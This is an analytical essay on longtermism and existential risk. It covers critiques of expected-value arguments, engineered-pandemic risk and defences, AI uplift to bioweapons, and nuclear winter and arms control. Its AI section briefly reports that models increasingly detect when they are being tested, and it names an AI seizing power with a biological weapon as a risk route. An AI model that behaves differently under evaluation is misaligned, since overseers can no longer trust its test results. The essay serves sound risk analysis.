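In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applies similar reasoning to well-known calculations. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that this reduction is in cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any point in the billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be below about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than Ord's figure for this century. People today can do little about the risk in most of those centuries. Bostrom's calculation would be correct if risk almost disappeared after this century, so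 his mistake was not stating that assumption.

Another error is to ignore background risk, the danger from everything a project does not address. Preventing a pandemic saves few future lives if something else soon kills everyone. Thorstad applies this point to the estimates by Millett and Snyder-Beattie that Greaves and MacAskill used. One of their three methods implied that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would save a year of life for between $18 and $50. Adding a total existential risk of 20% a century raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also assumed that the spending would reduce biological risk in every future century. If it reduces the risk only in this century, a year of life costs between $35,000 and $100,000.

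Bednets save a year of life for about $100. With both corrections, all three methods give a higher figure, and the most favourable gives between $250 and $1,000. If the total risk is 1% a century instead of 20%, only the most favourable method beats bednets again. These results apply only to the costly and barely effective programme that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. A cheaper project that removed more of the risk could still do better than bednets.

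The last error is to estimate the future population from how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support, as longtermists often do, when people may choose to have fewer children. The world's fertility rate has fallen from over 5 children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and in many countries it is well below 2. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the global rate settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. With 30 billion future lives, Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about AI safety would give 0.03 lives saved per $100, about the same as bednets.

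Birth rates might recover if groups that have many children come to make up more of the population, or if technology makes raising children easier. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling quickly even in the groups where it is highest, and that washing machines and disposable nappies did not stop the decline. Still, no projection of family size over thousands of years deserves much confidence. Low human birth rates would not limit the number of digital minds if their makers designed them to multiply.

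Whether the argument survives a high risk of extinction depends partly on how quickly people choose to settle space. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, humanity starts settling the stars a thousand years from now and expands at a tenth of the speed of light. Spending $1 million to prevent extinction then does more good than spending it on global health if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad supposes instead that settlers spend a thousand years building up each new world before moving on to the next star, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15% a century.

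### Can anyone tell which acts help?

Cluelessness is the problem that we cannot tell whether an act helps or harms the far future. A driver who accidentally kills someone might have killed the future founder of a world government or that founder's chief opponent, and the government might have been a bad one. When there is no more reason to expect one distant result than another, people can reasonably ignore them. Deciding what to do is harder when there are serious reasons on both sides.

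Technology to deflect asteroids is one example. It could save humanity from an impact, but an army could also use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Ord thinks developing it now would probably increase the danger.

Longtermists usually reply that extinction is an exception, because people can identify some of the threats and some ways to reduce them. Thorstad thinks this reply is hasty, because if experts overlooked three considerations that change their estimates by orders of magnitude, they have probably overlooked others. That is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but it doesn't show that preventing extinction is as likely to do harm as good. It also doesn't give someone who cares about the far future a reason to prefer bednets, since saving a child's life has distant effects that nobody can predict either.

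### Should tiny probabilities decide everything?

Fanaticism is the willingness to let a tiny probability of vast value outweigh any ordinary benefit. Maximizing expected value seems to require fanaticism, for example about the small chance that humanity will fill the Milky Way. Bernard argues that anyone who bases their priorities on the hope that safe AI will end the time of perils must at least be willing to act on chances below 1%. Some rival theories of choice give less weight to small probabilities, or more weight to avoiding bad results.

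The argument depends on two probabilities. The first is the chance that a project prevents a catastrophe. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, spending $1 billion on AI safety has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, but Ord's estimate of the risk would raise that to 1 in 1,000. Governments often spend money to prevent accidents at least that unlikely. The objection is much stronger against the second probability, the chance that the future is enormous. A longtermist can avoid most of this objection by leaving out digital minds and settlement of the galaxy, as Greaves and MacAskill did in their smallest estimate. A high risk now makes it more likely that a project prevents a catastrophe, but if the risk is high in every century, an enormous future becomes less likely.

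Ignoring small probabilities altogether would be a mistake. An aircraft might have thousands of parts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a flight, and an engineer who ignored every such chance would build a dangerous one. Anyone who rejects fanaticism therefore needs a rule that still counts small risks when they add up, and it is hard to state one that does not seem arbitrary.

### Would the future be good?

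On the total view, preventing extinction is good only if the lives that follow are good on the whole. Suppose the future has an 80% chance of being worth 100 and a 20% chance of being worth −100. Its expected value is 60. If the bad future were worth −500, the expected value would be −20, even though a good future would still be four times as likely as a bad one.

Bernard finds some reason for hope in the past two centuries, which brought economic growth, better health and a higher quality of life. Animals are a greater worry. Factory farming causes suffering on a huge scale, many wild animals may have bad lives, and people might take both kinds of suffering to other planets. Digital minds could outnumber everyone else, and if they were conscious but had no rights, their owners would have a financial reason to exploit them. Current trends cannot confirm the view of some existential risk researchers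 that the future will probably be wonderful if humanity survives.

A longtermist who shares this worry could work on improving the future instead of making sure that it happens. Survivors might also correct their mistakes, if bad values or institutions have not become permanent. Doubts about future lives do not make it acceptable to let billions of people die.

### Which objections matter for people alive today?

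Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for the sake of living people alone. His argument from constant risk concerns the centuries after this one, so it does not weaken that case. Falling birth rates, cluelessness about distant effects and doubts about the quality of far-future lives do not weaken it either. For people alive today, a higher risk means more to gain from cutting it by a given proportion. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, cutting a one-in-six risk by 1% saves about 13 million lives in expectation, while cutting a 0.1% risk by the same proportion saves 80,000.

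Doubts about the danger, or about whether anyone can reduce it, affect both cases. If AI systems capable of killing everyone never arrive, or if safety research does not work, the money helps neither present nor future people. A project that backfires could harm both. Worries about small probabilities also apply to both cases, since $100 has the same tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe whether or not we count future people. But someone who counts only the eight billion people alive today cannot offset a very small chance with a larger number of future lives, so she needs better evidence that the project will work.

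## Why do longtermists work on pandemics, and on which ones?

Disease has killed more people than any other kind of disaster. The 1918 flu killed more than 50 million, and the Black Death killed over a quarter of Europe's population. Longtermists therefore have more historical evidence about pandemics than about AI, but none of it comes from a pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen, the kind they fear most.

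### Why engineered pandemics?

Public health officials mostly prepare for likely outbreaks. Suppose a new flu has a 10% chance of appearing in the next decade and would kill 10 million people, while an engineered pathogen has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing and would kill everyone. The expected deaths among people alive today are similar, at one million for the flu and 800,000 for the pathogen. A health ministry could sensibly start with the flu, which is likelier and more familiar. But if 10¹⁴ people are still to come, the expected loss from the engineered pathogen also includes ten billion future lives.

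Longtermists doubt that nature will produce a pandemic of the second kind. A pathogen that quickly kills its host often has less chance to spread, so evolution tends not to make diseases as deadly as they could be. Ord adds that a natural extinction risk above 0.1% a century would not fit with how long humans and similar species have survived. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) notes that no existing disease is at once extremely contagious, extremely lethal, resistant to treatment and able to spread worldwide. But each of these traits exists in some disease, and biotechnology might allow someone to combine them.

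Andrew Snyder-Beattie now runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, he gives a personal estimate that over 99% of the biological risk of extinction comes from technology. He also estimates that attacks on crops make up less than 5% of existential biological risk, because crop diseases tend to spread slowly, farmers grow many different plants, and factories could make emergency food from natural gas.

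A statistical argument also supports concentrating on the worst cases. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite research on terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, which implies that attacks with more than 1,000 casualties are only about 30 times rarer than attacks that kill one person. If harm rises a thousandfold while probability falls thirtyfold, the largest attacks account for most of the expected deaths. If the pattern held for still larger attacks, about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than five billion people. That extrapolates very far from a record in which most attacks killed few people or none, so it is poor evidence about the chance of billions of deaths, though it is a fair reason to plan for an attack worse than any in the past.

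### Weapons programmes, accidents and easier biology

In most years of the last century, at least one government ran an offensive biological weapons programme. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases of use or possible use between 1915 and 2000, most of them before the Biological Weapons Convention banned these weapons. The Soviet programme was the largest, with 9,000 scientists at its height. Some of them tried to make pathogens deadlier and harder to treat, but there is no evidence that any state has tried to make a weapon that could end humanity.

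States have usually preferred biological weapons that do not spread from person to person, since a contagious one could infect their own citizens. This does not reassure Snyder-Beattie much, because Soviet scientists worked on contagious weapons anyway. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, he argues that a government would probably never release such a weapon on purpose, and that over 80% of the danger from state programmes comes from accidents and unauthorised releases.

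Pathogens have also escaped from civilian laboratories. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, estimated in a report for the US government that accidents in American laboratories doing research that makes pathogens more dangerous have between a 0.002% and 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie add other countries and deliberate misuse, which raises the range to between 0.016% and 0.8%. The upper figure implies about one such pandemic every 125 years. They assume that one in 10,000 of these pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe, but admit that this number is somewhat arbitrary. Laboratory escapes are therefore much stronger evidence for a risk of another COVID-19 than for a risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie attributes only about 5% of the total risk to well-intentioned accidents. He keeps the figure that high partly because some scientists had hoped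 to create mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which might infect people, animals and plants.

Snyder-Beattie attributes most of the risk to terrorists and other small groups, who have so far killed very few people with biological weapons. The deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. He thinks technology has been the main obstacle and is getting easier to overcome. The cost of reading a genome fell by a factor of 10,000 in little more than a decade, and in 2017 scientists assembled a virus harmless to humans from mail-order DNA that cost about $100,000.

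On the other hand, the United States trains nearly 10,000 people a year to doctoral level in biology and biomedicine. Far more people have advanced skills now than in 2001, yet nobody has carried out a deadlier attack there since. Perhaps skilled people almost never want to commit mass murder, or perhaps the hard part is something a doctorate does not teach. Snyder-Beattie says he is much less certain of his ranking of possible culprits than of his ranking of possible targets, which seems right.

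### Could a pandemic kill everyone?

To cause human extinction, a disease would have to reach the remotest communities, infect people with rare genetic resistance, and overcome every treatment and precaution. Scientists have confirmed only one mammal extinction from disease, that of a rat on Christmas Island. The worst recorded human losses came when European diseases, often several at once, reached Native American peoples who had no immunity. The Western Abenaki survived as a people despite losing 98% of their population.

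Thorstad (2023) argues in *Exaggerating the risks* that Ord gives almost no support for his estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics. Ord describes the size of the Soviet bioweapons programme, but Thorstad cites an expert who concluded that it never produced a weapon able to change the outcome of a battle. Gryphon's thousand-page report modelled at most 80 million deaths. Public health measures also work better than pessimists suggest. For example, restrictions in Wuhan and the surrounding province may have reduced COVID-19 cases 67-fold by the end of February 2020.

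Thorstad also says the research record shows that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, did not want to destroy humanity. Ord, like Millett and Snyder-Beattie, says that it did. If Thorstad is right, longtermists have lost their best example of a well-resourced group with that aim.

These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 1 in 30, which Ord does not derive from anything. They are weaker evidence that the risk is tiny, because the Soviet failures show what scientists could do with the tools of the time, while Ord's estimate covers the next hundred years. However, Glenn Cross and Seth Carus argue that advances in biotechnology do not automatically lead governments to start weapons programmes, according to a summary of their work by CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. But Williams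 reports that both experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected several countries to be under suspicion of having such programmes by 2050.

Snyder-Beattie has moved part of the way towards the sceptics. He now believes that even exotic pathogens are unlikely to kill everyone directly, because people can stay apart to survive a disease that spreads between humans. He thinks most of the existential risk comes from indirect routes, such as a pandemic that kills so many people that the survivors can never rebuild industry, or an AI system that uses a biological weapon to seize power. The remaining disagreement is therefore largely about whether civilisation would recover from an enormous loss of life. Medieval Europe recovered after some regions lost between a quarter and a half of their people, but nobody has evidence about a worldwide loss of 90%.

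### How do the measures work?

An attacker can choose a pathogen that nobody has prepared for, so a list of known threats will never be complete. Snyder-Beattie (2025), in *The Four Pillars*, therefore favours defences that depend only on what every pathogen must do. A pathogen must enter a human body, and to cause a catastrophe it must also spread widely, which makes it possible to detect.

**Protective equipment.** The lungs are the hardest route into the body to protect, because people can sterilise water and surfaces but can't stop breathing. A reusable rubber respirator costs less than $50, works for six months without new filters and can be stored for over ten years. It typically lets through about 1 in 100 particles. If an infected person also wears one that filters outgoing air, only about 1 in 10,000 gets from one person to the other. Snyder-Beattie would stockpile respirators for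 the workers who keep power, water and hospitals running. Estimates from various studies range from 12 to 45 million such workers in the United States. He thinks 30 million respirators could cost under $500 million, or less than $17 each, so the plan depends on prices well below those he gives for most current models. It also depends on people wearing the respirators properly, which he assumes fear of death would ensure.

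**Cleaner indoor air.** People can't eat or sleep in respirators, so they also need safe rooms. Filters remove particles from the air, and far-ultraviolet lamps can kill pathogens in it. If a pathogen could survive in soil or dust, isolation would not be enough, and households would have to turn their homes into something like a hospital cleanroom. Snyder-Beattie proposes a guidebook that would let untrained people do this within two weeks, reducing their exposure by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. He calls the idea speculative and wants $5–10 million a year to test it.

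**Wastewater sequencing.** Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, whereas an ordinary test looks for one known pathogen. Analysts can therefore look for unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common. This matters most if people spread an infection for months or years before they feel ill, which RAND (2025), the American research institute, calls a "silent" scenario. Snyder-Beattie's target is to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before it has infected most of the world. If infections double every three days, a month allows ten doublings, which multiply cases by about 1,000, so the pathogen must be detected when only about 0.1% of people have caught it.

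He thinks early programmes could do this for under $100 million a year. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite a US-wide monitoring plan that would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. The lower figure can only be right if far fewer samples are enough.

**Screening of DNA orders.** Biologists buy custom-made DNA from specialist companies. Some of these companies compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and, if they find a match, check who the customer is and what the DNA is for. Ord reported in 2020 that companies screened about 80% of orders. This leaves a serious gap, because a would-be attacker can choose a company that doesn't screen.

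**Broad vaccine platforms** are general methods for making vaccines, in which developers change only the part specific to the new disease. Developers can also prepare prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics. Both would save a lot of time in a natural outbreak. Snyder-Beattie expects them to help less against a determined attacker, who could choose a pathogen outside the range they cover. He still counts rapid development of treatments as his fourth pillar, and sees respirators, protected buildings and early detection as ways to keep people alive until treatments are ready.

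The Biological Weapons Convention has no effective way to check whether its members obey it. In 2017 its support unit had three staff and cost under $1 million a year, while the equivalent body for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. Ord recommends raising the unit's budget to $80 million and giving its staff power to investigate suspected breaches. If most of the danger comes from small groups, as Snyder-Beattie believes, the treaty matters less than DNA screening. But strengthening it would be cheap and could still reduce the danger of accidents in secret state programmes.

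The table sorts these measures by how much they would help in another outbreak like COVID-19, assuming that one had a natural origin.

| Measure | Danger it mainly covers | Value in a natural, COVID-like outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Wastewater sequencing | Any new pathogen, especially a silent one | High, through earlier warning |
| Vaccine platforms | Natural pandemics and some engineered ones | High |
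| Filters and ultraviolet light | Airborne disease | High |
| Respirator stockpile | Airborne disease | Some, mainly for health workers |
| DNA screening | Engineered pathogens | None |
| Stronger weapons convention | State weapons and accidents with them | None |
| Emergency cleanrooms at home | Pathogens that persist outdoors | Very little |

Someone who cares only about likely outbreaks would fund much of this list anyway. Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic measures they recommend would be worth their cost even if they protected only against COVID-like pandemics. Their calculation covers a whole package, so it doesn't show that each measure would be worth its cost by itself. Longtermism makes the most difference to the home cleanrooms and the size of the respirator stockpile, because tens of millions of workers would need that much protection only in a pandemic far deadlier than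 COVID.

### Does AI raise the danger?

Chatbots can explain laboratory methods and suggest why an experiment failed. Biological design tools, a different kind of AI, predict the shapes of proteins or design new ones, but are hard to use without training. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the early research and found no sign of immediate risk from the models then available, though it judged many of the studies speculative or methodologically weak.

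A few months later, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory troubleshooting, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, had written the questions, which stump experts.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial to test whether that knowledge would help beginners in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model how scientists build a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people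 with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that chance easily explains.

The AI group did slightly better on most of the separate tasks and got further through the procedures. Pooling all the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. Participants in both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

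So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core sequence. The trial is still evidence against a large effect, because experts and superforecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. A real attacker would also face problems the trial left out, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project.

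The trial doesn't show what later models can do, and AI companies have become less confident since it ended. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it applied stricter safeguards than it uses for less capable models, but said it was unsure how well its test results apply to the real world. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to trust.

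Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about skilled people than about novices. When Google and Anthropic asked specialists to try to misuse their models, the models generally sped up experts but confused beginners. A trial with novices, however large, is therefore weak evidence of what a trained virologist could do with AI. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects AI agents to operate biological design tools on a user's behalf, which would let less skilled people use those tools too. Most of the tools are open-source, so nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

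AI could also help defenders. A CGSR (2026) workshop concluded that it can help them detect an attack, find whoever was responsible and develop treatments faster. Snyder-Beattie expects defenders to have the advantage in detection, because recognising a dangerous sequence should be easier than designing one. That advantage depends on continued funding for monitoring.

### Funding and policy

Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme had given out hundreds of millions of dollars by August 2025, when 80,000 Hours interviewed Snyder-Beattie. He believes that respirators, protected buildings and detection could provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. Governments spend far more on health security in general. The US government expected to spend almost $13 billion on it in 2017, and the Biden administration's 2023 budget requested $88.2 billion over five years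 for pandemic preparedness and biodefence. But 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* points out that relatively few people in the field work specifically on engineered or catastrophic pandemics. A donor who concentrates on these may therefore still achieve a lot.

American policy has not kept up with the concern. In 2023 President Biden ordered federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from companies that screen their orders. President Trump cancelled that order before the rule took effect. His own order would have extended screening to researchers without federal funding, but the government missed its deadline for producing the new framework. In early 2026, when screening was still voluntary for all American buyers and sellers, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make it compulsory.

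CGSR contrasts the Pentagon's renewed interest in deterring biological attacks with the lack of concern two years earlier. Civilian defences have weakened. In 2025 the Trump administration laid off nearly a quarter of the staff of the Department of Health and Human Services, and cut the capacity of the agencies that track outbreaks, approve vaccines and fund medical research. Those agencies would have to respond to an engineered pandemic as well as a natural one.

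## Is nuclear war a danger to the long-term future?

Unlike a pathogen that could end civilisation, which is still hypothetical, nuclear weapons already exist in large numbers. The United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 warheads, about 1,700 of them on long-range missiles and bombers, according to expert estimates in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). A nuclear war could kill billions of people and still make little difference to the far future. To judge the danger, a longtermist has to ask how likely a large war is, how many people it would kill, and whether the survivors would rebuild.

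### How likely is a large nuclear war?

Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next 100 years at about 5%. Shulman and Thornley put it at around 3%, and say that other published estimates roughly agree. Some of those estimates are much higher when converted to a whole century. Luisa Rodriguez combined forecasts from experts and superforecasters and got a 0.38% chance each year of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, which would be about 32% over 100 years if that rate stayed constant. Martin Hellman estimates a 0.02% to 0.5% chance each year that a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 leads to such a war, or between 2% and 39% over a century.

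A nuclear war might stop after a few explosions, which could explain part of the gap between Rodriguez's figure and Ord's. The two figures are consistent if about one in six US-Russian nuclear wars would become full-scale.

The long peace between the United States and Russia is weak evidence about the risk of nuclear war, because it would be unsurprising at either estimated rate. Both countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949. At 0.38% a year, they had about a 75% chance of avoiding nuclear war for the next 77 years, and at Ord's rate they had a 96% chance of avoiding a full-scale one. Declassified records describe many accidents and false alarms, but these are hard to interpret because each one shows both that something went wrong and that somebody caught it. Shulman and Thornley think it would be reckless to assume a risk below 1% this century, and 1% seems a safe minimum.

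### How could burning cities cause a famine?

Nuclear winter is the cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight around the world. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, describes the steps by which a nuclear war could cause it.

1. The heat of an explosion ignites material kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires in the rubble.
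2. If there is enough fuel, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, with a column of hot air that carries soot upwards.
3. Soot that stays in the lower atmosphere soon settles or washes out in rain. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can remain for years.
4. The soot spreads and blocks sunlight, which cools the land, reduces rainfall and damages crops.

Sunlight also heats the dark soot, which lifts it further (*Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, 2007). In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, Mills and colleagues (2014) modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 weapons about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. They calculated that the soot in the stratosphere would take 8.7 years to fall to about 37% of its original amount. The ozone layer would thin by 20–50% over populated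 areas, letting in more ultraviolet light.

The table gives results from a set of linked climate, crop and fishery models. The first five rows cover wars between India and Pakistan, and the last covers a war between Russia and the United States with its allies, in which China is also attacked.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Size of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
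|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the last row, average temperatures in farming regions fall by up to 14.8°C, and the main crops yield about 90% fewer calories in the third and fourth years. In every row, famine kills far more people than the explosions do, and most of those who starve live in countries that were not attacked or took no part in the war.

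These death tolls depend heavily on what people do after the war. The models assume that countries stop trading food, that people eat everything in storage during the first year, and that farmers don't switch to hardier crops. They also assume that half of the grain normally fed to livestock goes to people instead. With 47 million tonnes of soot, the world could still feed everyone if people ate all the crops now grown for animals and wasted nothing, and if countries shared food equally. That is unlikely after a nuclear war, but it means that the collapse of trade causes many of the 2.5 billion deaths. On the other hand, the models leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the famine worse.

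The largest war in the table also looks too large for today's arsenals. It uses 4,400 warheads, while the United States and Russia together have about 3,400 on long-range missiles and bombers. The National Academies think a country is more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it, and their largest scenario uses 2,000 warheads. If the amount of soot were proportional to the number of warheads, 2,000 would produce about 68 million tonnes. The real figure could be lower, because many warheads would hit missile silos and bases instead of cities.

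### The dispute about nuclear winter

Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, reached a very different result for a war between India and Pakistan. They work at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. They modelled the war from the fireball through to the world's climate and found only limited, brief changes in temperature, mostly around the Arctic.

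They disagree with Mills and colleagues mainly about the fires. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the different results to assumptions about how much soot a burning city would produce and what kind of fire would follow an explosion. If the fires never merged into firestorms, most of the soot might stay low enough for rain to remove it.

A later study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), modelled individual smoke plumes and put their soot into a climate model. ZME Science, a news site, reports that the world would cool by 1–1.5°C if dense city centres burned, but hardly at all if suburbs burned. Each side could therefore be right about some targets.

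Recent forest fires support one step in the argument for nuclear winter. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 reached the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and made it rise further, and it stayed there for many months. But these fires put at most 20,000 tonnes of soot there, 1/250 of the soot from the smallest war in the table, and they don't show how a modern city would burn. The National Academies say that fires in past wars may also be poor guides to that, because building materials and fire safety have changed.

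Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He suspects that the laboratories' interests affect their judgement, since nuclear winter would make even a successful first strike disastrous for the attacker. That is a reason to want independent checks, but it isn't evidence about how much soot a city would produce. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own assessment in 2027.

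Until then, the possibility of famine deserves a lot of weight. A 50% chance that the last row is right would still mean 2.7 billion expected deaths if such a war happened. Reisner and colleagues' result is also weaker evidence about a war between the United States and Russia, which would involve many more and larger weapons. Compared with Rodriguez, Shulman thinks severe nuclear winter is less likely and emergency measures are more likely to prevent starvation, but he still expects a war between those two countries to kill billions.

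### Would humanity recover?

The models behind the table use the 2010 population, which was 6.7 billion in the countries they cover. Even the worst modelled war would leave about 1.4 billion people with food after two years. The same share of today's population would be about 1.6 billion, roughly as many people as were alive in 1900. These survivors would have books, tools and skills that no earlier society had when it industrialised. Some would live in countries that could still feed themselves. In the models, Australia's wheat harvest falls only slightly or grows, and New Zealand also does better than most countries, though both would probably receive many refugees.

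Ord estimates the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1%, a fiftieth of his estimate of the chance of a full-scale nuclear war. If only a full-scale war could cause an existential catastrophe, his estimates imply that humanity would have about a 98% chance of eventually recovering from such a war. Shulman and Thornley note that recovery could take many millennia.

The 98% figure is a subjective estimate. Survivors might struggle to rebuild industry because earlier generations have used the coal and oil that were easiest to reach. A pandemic or a second war could also strike while they were weak.

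Given these figures, a longtermist can think nuclear war terrible and still rank it well below AI. A 5% chance of a war that kills five billion people amounts to 250 million expected deaths. But Ord estimates the existential risk from AI at 10%, a hundred times his figure for nuclear war. Even if humanity could never recover from a full-scale war, the existential risk from nuclear war would be 5%, half the risk from AI.

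That ranking depends on Ord's high estimate for AI. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI and Ord's 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war would consider the two risks equal if they thought humanity had a 7.6% chance of never recovering from the war.

### What could make nuclear war matter more?

Survivors might rebuild cities and factories but not democracy or tolerance. A war could leave military governments in charge or make people more hostile to outsiders, and institutions from that period might last. Suppose humanity always recovers from a full-scale war, but the future is then worth 10% less on average. A 5% chance of war would reduce the expected value of the future by 0.5%, five times the loss from a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe.

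The 10% figure is only an illustration, and the effect could even go the other way. Survivors might become more careful with dangerous technology, or agree to institutions that rival states would reject today. Still, it would be surprising if the deaths of billions of people made politics better on average, so the political effects of a nuclear war are a fair reason to think that 0.1% understates the danger.

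Conflict between great powers could also make other catastrophes more likely. Governments that fear a war have a reason to restart biological weapons programmes and to deploy AI systems before testing them properly. They would also find it harder to agree on safety rules. If conflict raised the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 11%, the extra percentage point would be ten times Ord's estimate of the risk from nuclear war.

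New technology could make nuclear war more likely. The threat of retaliation deters each side only while it believes the other could strike back. Shulman and Thornley mention the possibility that most nuclear risk comes from future technologies that put this ability in doubt. For example, if AI could find submarines that are now almost impossible to track, their owner might fear losing them and feel pressure to fire first.

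These arguments give longtermists strong reasons to work on relations between the United States, China and Russia, but much weaker reasons to work on projects that would help only after a war had begun.

### Preventing a war or limiting the harm

Arms control treaties can make war less likely even when they don't reduce arsenals much. Inspections and data exchanges let each side know what weapons the other has, so neither has to plan for the worst it can imagine.

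If countries took their missiles off alert, crews would need hours or days to prepare them for launch, so a leader who received a false warning would have time to discover the mistake. The main objection is that both sides might rush to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis, and each could take the other's preparations for an attack. Submarines reduce this problem because a country that expects some of its weapons to survive a first strike can wait before responding.

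Governments could also agree that only a person may order a launch. They could still use AI in early-warning systems, where it might catch errors that tired officers miss. But a leader with five minutes to decide may simply approve whatever the computer recommends, so the rule would work best if leaders also had more time.

Smaller arsenals would limit the harm, but the cuts would have to be very deep. In the table, even 250 weapons of 100 kilotons leave two billion people without food. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Very small arsenals might create a new danger, since a rival could hope to destroy a country's whole arsenal in one attack.

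Foods that need little or no sunlight could reduce deaths from famine. Candidates include mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from wood and plant fibre, and protein from microbes that feed on natural gas. Producers would find it very hard to expand quickly enough to help in the second year, when stored food would have run out. Governments would therefore need to test the methods and plan factories in advance. The same foods would help after a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact. If Reisner and colleagues are right about smoke, these foods would matter much less in a nuclear war.

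Private donors can pay for research on these foods directly. They can't reduce an arsenal or change a missile's alert status themselves, so they can only fund policy research, campaigns and unofficial talks, and hope that governments act.

### Arms control in 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the American and Russian arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. It had already lost much of its force. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 but promised to respect the caps, and later offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did the same.

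President Trump did not take up the offer, because he wants a new treaty that includes China. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to over 600. That is still less than a sixth of the American arsenal, and China refuses to accept limits. Russia replies that a wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

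The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both sides saw the need to begin talks as soon as possible. Nearly eight months later, its spokesman complained that the talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

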